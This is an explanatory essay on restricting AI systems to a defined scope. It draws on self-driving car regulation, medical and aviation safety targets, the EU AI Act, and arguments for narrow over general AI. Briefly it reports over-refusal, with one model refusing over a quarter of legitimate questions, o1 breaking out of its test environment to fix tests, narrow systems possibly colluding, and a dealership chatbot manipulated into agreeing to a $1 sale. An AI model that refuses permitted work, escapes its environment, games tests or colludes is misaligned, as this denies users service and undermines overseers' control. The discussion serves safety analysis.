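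An instruction to refuse off-topic requests depends entirely on the model. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, instructed general models to act as 21 single-purpose assistants, such as a bank helper, and asked them exam questions from unrelated subjects. These are some of the English results:

| Model | Off-topic questions refused | In-scope questions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.9% | 94.8% |
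| GPT-5 | 98.4% | 99.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95.1% | 99.8% |
| Mistral (24 billion parameters) | 99.9% | 73.1% |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion) | 69.7% | 99.6% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 25.5% | 99.5% |

Mistral refused nearly every off-topic question but also more than a quarter of legitimate ones. Most models did much worse when the off-topic questions were disguised as relevant. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. But exam questions are easier to recognize as off-topic than many requests a real assistant would receive.

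Adding a short reminder after each question to follow the original instructions raised Llama 3.3's refusal rate for out-of-scope questions to 98.4% and barely affected its acceptance of in-scope ones. The same reminder halved the share of in-scope questions that Gemma 3 27B accepted. An operator therefore has to test this kind of fix on the model it will use.

Referral to a person is most dependable when a fixed rule triggers it, such as requiring an employee to approve every refund above $200. If the model selects which cases to refer, it can miss the ones it misinterprets. Too many referrals also defeat the purpose of automation. Developers of coding agents introduced automatic permission checks partly because frequent approval requests interrupted the work.

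### Scope in safety engineering

Regulators of cars, medical devices and aircraft usually judge a product's safety for a stated use. For self-driving cars, this use is defined by the operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is designed to drive, such as places, road types, weather and times of day. California's 2018 rules required manufacturers to certify that their driverless cars could not operate outside this domain. Manufacturers also had to list common conditions, such as snow or construction zones, that the cars could not handle reliably.

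The domain also determines which evidence counts. In its draft *Proposed Regulatory Text* (2025), the California Department of Motor Vehicles asked some applicants for the number of test miles driven within the domain named in their application.

Medical regulators similarly authorize a device for a specific intended use. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized IDx-DR, software that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina without needing a doctor to interpret them. The authorization covered adults with diabetes who had not previously been diagnosed with the eye disease, and photographs from one camera model. It allowed the software either to refer the patient to an eye specialist or to advise another screening in 12 months.

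In a study of 900 patients, IDx-DR correctly identified 87.4% of those with more than mild disease and 89.5% of those without it. A clinic can use these figures because it knows which patients and camera they apply to. However, US doctors may generally use an authorized device for other purposes, so the intended use limits what a manufacturer can claim more than how doctors use the device.

Aviation adds numerical targets. The US Federal Aviation Administration's advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* sets lower permitted probabilities for more severe failures of an airliner's systems:

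| Severity | Typical effect | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major | A significant increase in the crew's workload, possibly with injuries | 1 in 100,000 or less |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million or less |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion or less |

The last figure comes from a rough calculation. Historically, airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of these accidents, or about one per 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic system failures, so they limited each to one per billion hours.

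Nobody can confirm such a rate by testing alone, because by the rule of three it would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of flying. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the failure rates of components and add backups. If two units each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in 10 billion. As with ensembles, a shared fault would make that figure far too low. For software, regulators rely on strict development processes because they have no accepted way to estimate the probability of an error.

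These targets would be very hard to apply to a language model, because its developers can't calculate its failure rate from its parts. Its operator could still follow the general approach of naming each function, judging how much harm a failure of that function could do, and not using the model where that harm would be too great.

### Waymo's freeway ban

Waymo, a driverless-taxi company, began offering freeway trips in California in November 2025. In May 2026 its cars drove into freeway construction zones, and the company paused freeway rides nationwide until late July while it updated its software. Waymo's June recall report described more than a dozen such incidents, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

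The problem returned on November 5, when three cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. Waymo says the construction-zone incident caused no injuries or collisions.

On November 11 the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on California freeways. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the department called these operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" but allowed rides on city streets to continue. Waymo provides more than half a million of those a week. The company also paused freeway rides in its other markets, though Sataua (2026) notes in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that it kept testing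 on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

Less than two months earlier, Waymo had reported that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers over 270 million miles. That figure counts only crashes, so a car that enters a work zone without hitting anyone doesn't affect it. The human benchmark also excludes freeways, according to Waymo's description of its methods. The 82% figure is therefore weak evidence about freeway safety, and it doesn't conflict with the DMV's decision.

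Even on city streets, the reduction in crashes varies widely. In data to March 2026, Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury-causing collisions with other vehicles at intersections than the human benchmark, but only 48% fewer injury-causing front-to-rear collisions. The reduction in injury-causing crashes was 90% in San Francisco and 62% in Los Angeles, mostly because the human benchmarks differed. The benchmarks were 7.25 crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 2.42 in Los Angeles, while Waymo's rates were 0.70 and 0.91. Feng Guo, a Virginia Tech statistician quoted by Autonomous Vehicle International, argues that safety assessments should account for region, type of road and time of day.

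The DMV could ban one part of the service because Waymo's permits already described where its cars could drive. A restriction works best when the system can follow it without using the ability that has failed. Freeways are easy to exclude because they appear on the maps a car uses to plan its route. An order to stay out of construction closures would probably have achieved little, because the cars were already supposed to avoid them and had failed.

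The freeway ban limits the danger but doesn't fix the cause, since city streets also have roadworks and police cars. However, the same mistake is probably more dangerous at freeway speeds. Before freeway service can resume, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles within their operational design domain.

The operator of a general chatbot may find it harder to draw such a boundary, because there is no clear line where legal advice begins. Recognizing that a question about a late refund is a legal question may take much of the same understanding as answering it.

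### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act bases many of its rules on a system's intended purpose, the use its provider describes in instructions, sales material and technical documents. A system for ranking job applicants is high-risk because hiring is on the Act's list of sensitive uses. The provider must consider the intended purpose and foreseeable misuse, and test the system against measures and thresholds chosen in advance for that purpose. Unlike the aviation guidance, the Act doesn't specify a failure rate.

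A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose, so the Act gives its provider different duties, such as documenting the model and publishing a summary of its training data. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks. If a company takes a general chatbot that isn't classed as high-risk and changes its intended purpose to ranking job applicants, it takes on the duties of a provider of a high-risk system.

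Those high-risk duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products, such as toys and elevators, that certain EU safety laws cover.

Without a fixed purpose, it is also unclear what a test should measure. A system's overall failure rate is

F = Σ_j w_j f_j

where w_j is the share of requests of kind j and f_j is the failure rate on them. Suppose a model fails on 1% of invoices and 6% of contracts. Its overall rate is 1.5% for a company whose documents are one-tenth contracts and 5.5% for one whose documents are nine-tenths contracts. The model's developer doesn't know the shares in advance, and some customers will bring kinds of document that nobody has tested. The harm also depends on the use, since a wrong number matters more in a prescription than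 in a short story.

### Expanding scopes and unexpected requests

A restriction that is adequate at launch may not last. Until November 2025, Waymo's permits covered only the San Francisco Peninsula and San Jose in Northern California, and mainly the city of Los Angeles in Southern California. The state then enlarged both areas (CBS News, *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*). The California Public Utilities Commission later approved an updated passenger safety plan for a further expansion and a new vehicle (*Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026).

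Waymo needed official approval for these changes, but a company can often expand a chatbot's scope just by editing its instructions or connecting another tool. The tests the company ran before launch may not cover the new requests.

Users also ignore a system's intended scope. In December 2023, Business Insider reported that visitors to the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a California car dealership, had persuaded its chatbot to write computer code and to agree to sell a car for one dollar. Even rare requests like these can matter a great deal, because the break-even share of out-of-scope inputs can be very low when failures on them do more harm than failures on in-scope inputs.

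Events can also take a system outside its usual conditions without any user's involvement. The California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) notes that officials may need to send driverless trucks on detours from their normal routes. The state's newer rules also let officials order driverless cars to leave an area during a public safety incident, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

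An operator therefore needs to decide in advance what the system should do outside its scope. A chatbot can usually decline with little harm, though a hospital's appointment bot should still direct a patient with chest pain to emergency care. A driverless car has to find somewhere safe to stop, which can be difficult on a freeway.

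## The argument that a cost of generality favors narrower systems

An operator who restricts a general model to one job leaves its abilities unchanged. Some researchers go further and argue that developers should build narrower systems in the first place. The case from reliability has four premises:

1. With resources fixed, breadth lowers reliability on a task.
2. The best available specialist is also more reliable than the best available general system.
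3. Developers can test a narrower system over more of what it will meet in use.
4. Dividing work among narrow systems removes more failures than it adds at the joints, where one system hands over to the next.

The conclusion is that narrow systems are the safer choice where failure is costly.

Not everyone needs all four premises. A developer may want to know whether breadth itself makes a system less reliable, but a buyer only needs to know which existing system is more reliable. Better testing could justify choosing a narrow system even if it fails slightly more often than a general one, because an operator who knows the failure rate can plan for it. The connections between narrow systems matter only when a job has several parts.

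### Meanings of "narrow"

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposed an alternative to a single AI agent that can do everything. Many systems would each provide one service, such as translation or engineering design, and some would develop new services, so that together they could cover any task. A system with a narrow task can still have broad knowledge. A translation system, for example, translates a text and then stops. Knowing chemistry, history and psychology would improve its translations, and Drexler argues that it would still do nothing but translate.

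*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) defines narrow AI as AI that developers train for one task or a small set of tasks and must retrain for anything else. A top chess program may make moves nobody could predict, but it will only play chess. People can't fully predict even the kinds of things a general-purpose system will do.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls an AI narrow if its knowledge and skill cover only one field. A driving system can be narrow even though it acts on its own. The paper's main proposal, Scientist AI, is not narrow, because it would model the whole world. It would be limited instead by having no goals and very few ways to act.

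| Proposal | What it limits | What may stay broad |
|---|---|---|
| Drexler's AI services | The task each system performs | Each system's knowledge, and the range of tasks they cover together |
| Aguirre's narrow AI | The tasks developers train it for | A larger system that combines several such parts |
| Bengio and colleagues' narrow AI | Knowledge and skill | Freedom to act within its field |
| Scientist AI | Goals and ways to act | Knowledge of the world |

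The differences affect which proposals the first premise supports. Interference comes from broad training, so a translation system trained on chemistry and history could suffer from it as much as a chatbot. If broad training makes systems less reliable, that would be a reason to build the narrow AI that Aguirre and Bengio and colleagues describe, but a reason against building Drexler's well-informed translator.

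### Breadth with fixed resources

Joint training lowered the performance of Pan's small reward models by 8 to 15 points per task, while Nauman and colleagues' larger robot models did as well as specialist models or better. Drexler cites a case in between, a 2016 Google translation model that handled 12 language pairs with 278 million parameters, no more than a single-pair model, and came "reasonably close" to the best single-pair models.

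Whether this shows a small cost of breadth depends on what "fixed resources" means. Twelve separate models of that size would total about 3.3 billion parameters. If a developer had only 278 million to divide among them, each model would get about 23 million and might well do worse than the joint model. The premise is therefore easier to defend for someone who needs one language pair than for someone who needs all 12.

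Drexler also argues for handling unrelated fields in separate systems. Organic chemistry, financial management and customer relations share little knowledge, so a system gains little from learning them together. He expected diminishing returns from trying to cover all human knowledge with one system. General models have since performed better than that suggests. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), leading systems match or exceed experts on standardized tests in subjects from law to graduate-level science. But a comparison with human experts can't show whether a matched specialist system would have done better.

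### Newer and cheaper general models

Even if breadth harms a model, a buyer may be better off with a general one, because general models keep improving. BloombergGPT, a finance model, lost its lead on most financial tasks to general models within months.

General models also need less computation to run over time. Aguirre roughly estimates that generating text at the speed of human thought took about 3 × 10^15 operations a second with the original GPT-4, and as little as a tenth of that with a later model of similar ability. An operator could use the saved computation to run the model several times and take a majority vote, though this corrects only errors that vary from run to run.

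However, specialists improve too, because developers build most of them from general models. Suppose, using invented figures, that fine-tuning removes 40% of a general model's errors on a task, and that each new generation of general models makes 30% fewer errors than the last. If the first general model makes 100 errors on a test, its fine-tuned version makes 60. The next two general models make 70 and 49, so the specialist is more accurate than the first of these but not the second. A new specialist built from the latest model would make about 29 errors, provided fine-tuning still removes 40% of them.

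A specialized system's lead can therefore depend on whether someone keeps rebuilding the system. Even *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* relies on a kind of broad progress, because its goal is a system that can learn to outperform people at any important task they do. Such a system would specialize in what it learned, but its ability to learn would be very general.

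The known weaknesses of general models aren't always reasons to prefer specialized ones, either. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists poorer performance in languages that are less common in the training data as a weakness. A model specialized in such a language would have the same shortage of text, and adding other languages to the training data often helps.

### Testing and unusual cases

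*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper on policing, recommends narrow tools wherever they are viable, largely because developers can test them properly. When the task is bounded, the data defined and the outputs measurable, developers can specify what the tool should do and check whether it does. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of Aguirre's essay, sets a higher standard for systems that act on their own, whose developers should quantify the probability of a failure and justify the figure.

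A system can be easier to test thoroughly if it accepts fewer possible inputs. A form with four menus of ten options each allows 10,000 inputs, and a developer can try them all. A text box that accepts 20 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 allows 10^80. Most of these are nonsense, but there are still too many meaningful ones for a tester to try more than a sample.

This advantage comes from the form, though, and a general model behind the same form would receive the same 10,000 inputs. A small specialized model would still be cheaper to run, so the same budget would pay for more tests.

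A more serious objection is that a narrow task can have a very wide range of inputs. Aguirre acknowledges that narrow systems may fail on unusual cases, and gives driving as an example. Fairly small AI systems can drive with reasonable reliability, but he thinks driving safely enough takes extensive knowledge of the real world. A person who sees a ball roll into the street slows down because a child may follow, but a system that represents only vehicles, lanes and signs has no basis for doing so. If handling unusual cases takes broad understanding, then narrowing a system's knowledge could cause the rare, severe failures that testing is most likely to miss.

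General systems also struggle with unusual problems, even with their broad understanding. But a developer can train a system for a narrow task and still give it broad knowledge. Aguirre suggests spending half of a computing budget on general training and half on a narrow range of tasks, so that the system can draw on general ability when the narrow training falls short. This would work only if the narrow training left the general knowledge intact, which fine-tuning doesn't always do.

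### Five steps and four joints

Suppose five specialists process an invoice. One reads it, one matches it to an order, one checks the price, one chooses an account and one approves the payment. Each succeeds 99% of the time. If their failures are independent, all five succeed

0.99^5 ≈ 95.1%

of the time. A general system that completes the whole job 97% of the time is more reliable, even though each specialist fails on only 1% of its inputs.

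The example doesn't show that dividing the work caused the difference. If the general system also works through five independent steps, completing 97% of jobs means succeeding about 99.4% of the time at each step (0.97^(1/5) ≈ 0.994). It then completes more jobs because it is more reliable than the specialists at each step. If the specialists are more reliable, as the second premise states, they could complete more jobs than the general system. At 99.5% per step, they would complete 97.5% of jobs, provided nothing went wrong between steps.

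But handoffs between systems can also fail. One system may pass on a date in a format that the next one misreads, or leave out a note that the next one needs. Five specialists require four handoffs. If each handoff fails in 0.2% of jobs, the specialists' success rate falls from 97.5% to 96.7%, slightly below the general system's. The specialists stay ahead only if each handoff fails less than about once in 740 jobs.

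Joints also give an operator places to check the work. Drexler points out that developers can test components separately and have independent systems review one another's proposals. The effect can be large:

| Arrangement | Jobs completed correctly |
|---|---|
| Five specialists at 99%, no checks | 95.1% |
| Five specialists at 99.5%, each joint failing in 0.2% of jobs | 96.7% |
| General system, no checks | 97.0% |
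| Five specialists at 99.5%, perfect joints | 97.5% |
| General system, final check corrects half of all errors | 98.5% |
| Five specialists at 99%, checks correct 80% of errors at each step | 99.0% |

The last two rows assume that the checks never reject correct work. They also assume that the specialists have better checks than the general system, which may be realistic for invoices because an order number is easier to check than a finished decision to pay. To reach 99.0%, the general system would need a final check that corrects two-thirds of its errors.

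Shared errors can help a chain of specialists, although they weaken a majority vote. If all five specialists in a chain fail on the same 1% of invoices, the chain succeeds on 99% of them, which is more than if they failed on different invoices. Shared errors between a specialist and its checker are still harmful, because a checker built from the same starting model may accept the specialist's mistake.

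Drexler bases his case for dividing work on engineering practice rather than measured failure rates. He also says that interacting services could together start to behave like an agent with aims nobody intended, a risk the arithmetic leaves out. Bengio and colleagues similarly warn that narrow systems could collude.

### The cost of many systems

Drexler acknowledges the criticism that building many separate systems could be expensive, but he expects AI to automate much of the work. Aguirre concedes that a system made of separate parts may take more engineering than one large network. He sees this as a reason for legal limits on computation, which would make the large network less attractive.

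Maintenance could favor either approach. Suppose a company wants to show that the severe failure rate on each of ten jobs is below 1 in 10,000. If it uses ten specialists and replaces one, it needs about 30,000 new trials without a severe failure, plus tests of any connections between the new specialist and the others. If it uses one general model for all ten jobs, it needs about 300,000 such trials for each new version. But a new version may improve all ten jobs at once, while specialists have to be updated separately.

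### A separate argument from limited abilities

Narrow systems could be safer even if generality did not make systems less reliable. Suppose two systems each mishandle 1% of invoices. One can only answer "pay" or "hold", while the other can also send email and change a supplier's bank details. The difference in reliability, C_t, is zero, but the second system can do more harm when it fails or when a criminal tricks it. Removing an ability rules out some types of failure that add to expected harm.

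An operator can get part of this benefit without a narrower model. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes external controls, such as a disabled network connection, from limits in the AI itself, such as an inability to do something or a tendency to refuse. External controls are often easier to verify, since it is easier to confirm that a connection is disabled than that a model can't write malware. But they don't remove what the model has learned, and anyone who steals the model can run it without them.

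Removing knowledge can also make a system worse at its job. For example, the knowledge that helps a model translate a chemistry textbook could also help someone make a weapon. Leaving it out would make the model safer in that respect, but probably less accurate as a translator.

Bengio and colleagues are mainly concerned with loss of control, in which people can no longer stop or correct an AI. They argue that this danger requires intelligence, goals and ways to act, and that removing any one of these would prevent most of it. Making an AI narrow limits its intelligence. A developer can train a model on data for one task, or distill it from a general model, and then restrict its actions to that task. Bengio and colleagues think some narrow agents could operate safely this way, though some risk would remain.

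Scientist AI would instead have no goals and few ways of acting. One part would generate possible explanations of the data, and another would average over them to estimate the probability of an answer. Suppose two explanations are equally likely, and an action has a 20% chance of causing harm under one and no chance under the other. The average is 10%, whereas a model that settled on the second explanation would estimate 0%. An operator could use these estimates to block risky actions by other AI systems, including narrow ones.

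Broad knowledge leaves other risks in place. Bengio and colleagues accept that someone could use Scientist AI to design weapons. Someone could also turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do and carrying out the answers. The researchers propose using another copy to screen questions and answers for danger. They say a guard must be at least as capable as the system it guards, so a narrow model probably couldn't do this job. Scientist AI is also still a research plan. As far as its designers knew in 2025, nobody had tried the methods it relies on at the scale of the leading models.

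Aguirre worries most about systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He proposes strict liability for harm from these systems and lighter rules for more limited ones. A very capable general system may be easy to make autonomous, which is a reason to limit generality even in a system that only answers questions.

### Pressure toward agents

The writer Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools, which only supply information, will lose out to agents, which act on their own. The essay is about agency rather than breadth, since a driverless car is a narrow agent and a chatbot that only answers questions is a broad tool. The argument still matters for narrow systems because it predicts that users will abandon limits that reduce performance.

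Part of the argument is economic. If a person's approval takes up a share h of the time needed for a decision, speeding up everything else can make the decision at most 1/h times faster. A trading program that spends half its time waiting for approval can therefore become at most twice as fast. People also make mistakes. Gwern reports that by around 2007, wins in "advanced chess", where humans play with the help of engines, increasingly came from errors by the opposing human.

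The essay also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can do everything a tool can, and it can also choose which data to learn from and how long to work on a problem. With enough data, it can learn not to act when acting doesn't help, so it should do at least as well as a tool. This resembles the theorem that a specialist can't beat a general model with enough capacity, and it has a similar weakness, because it describes what an agent could achieve after learning enough. An agent that hasn't learned when to hold back can do harm that a tool can't. Gwern allows that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents.

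*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also claims that developers can't keep an AI a tool just by wanting to. Training for effectiveness tends to make AI systems more like agents, and companies have business reasons to build agents anyway. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests.

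*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) answers that a system can act even if the model inside it is not an agent. The model would only make predictions, while people or ordinary software that people have audited would hold the goals and take the actions. The model could use tools such as databases, but only to make its current prediction more accurate. This is a good reply to the claim that complex work needs an agentic model, but a weaker one to the economic argument, because any step that waits for a person still limits the speed of the whole system.

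### Tasks that meet the premises

Setting aside whether breadth itself causes harm, a buyer can ask the other three questions about a particular task:

| Task | Is the best specialist more reliable? | Can tests cover most of what it will meet? | Does the work divide cleanly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing chess moves | Yes, by far | Yes, by playing many games | No need to divide it |
| Sorting requests into one hospital's categories | Probably | Mostly | No need to divide it |
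| Processing standard invoices | Unclear | Mostly | Yes |
| Answering doctors' questions | Studies disagree | No | Partly |
| Driving | Probably, if it has broad knowledge | No | Partly |
| Open-ended research | Probably not | No | Rarely |

The argument works well for the first two tasks and could work for invoices if the specialists are good enough and the connections between them are reliable. It is weak for medical questions and driving, where failures can kill people. That danger is a reason to want a narrow, well-tested system, but it doesn't make the inputs more predictable.

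*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* concedes that public agencies will often find no viable narrow tool, because the training data doesn't exist, the task is too new or development would cost too much. A police force in that position can still apply the argument from limited abilities by giving a general system access only to the records and tools that the job requires.
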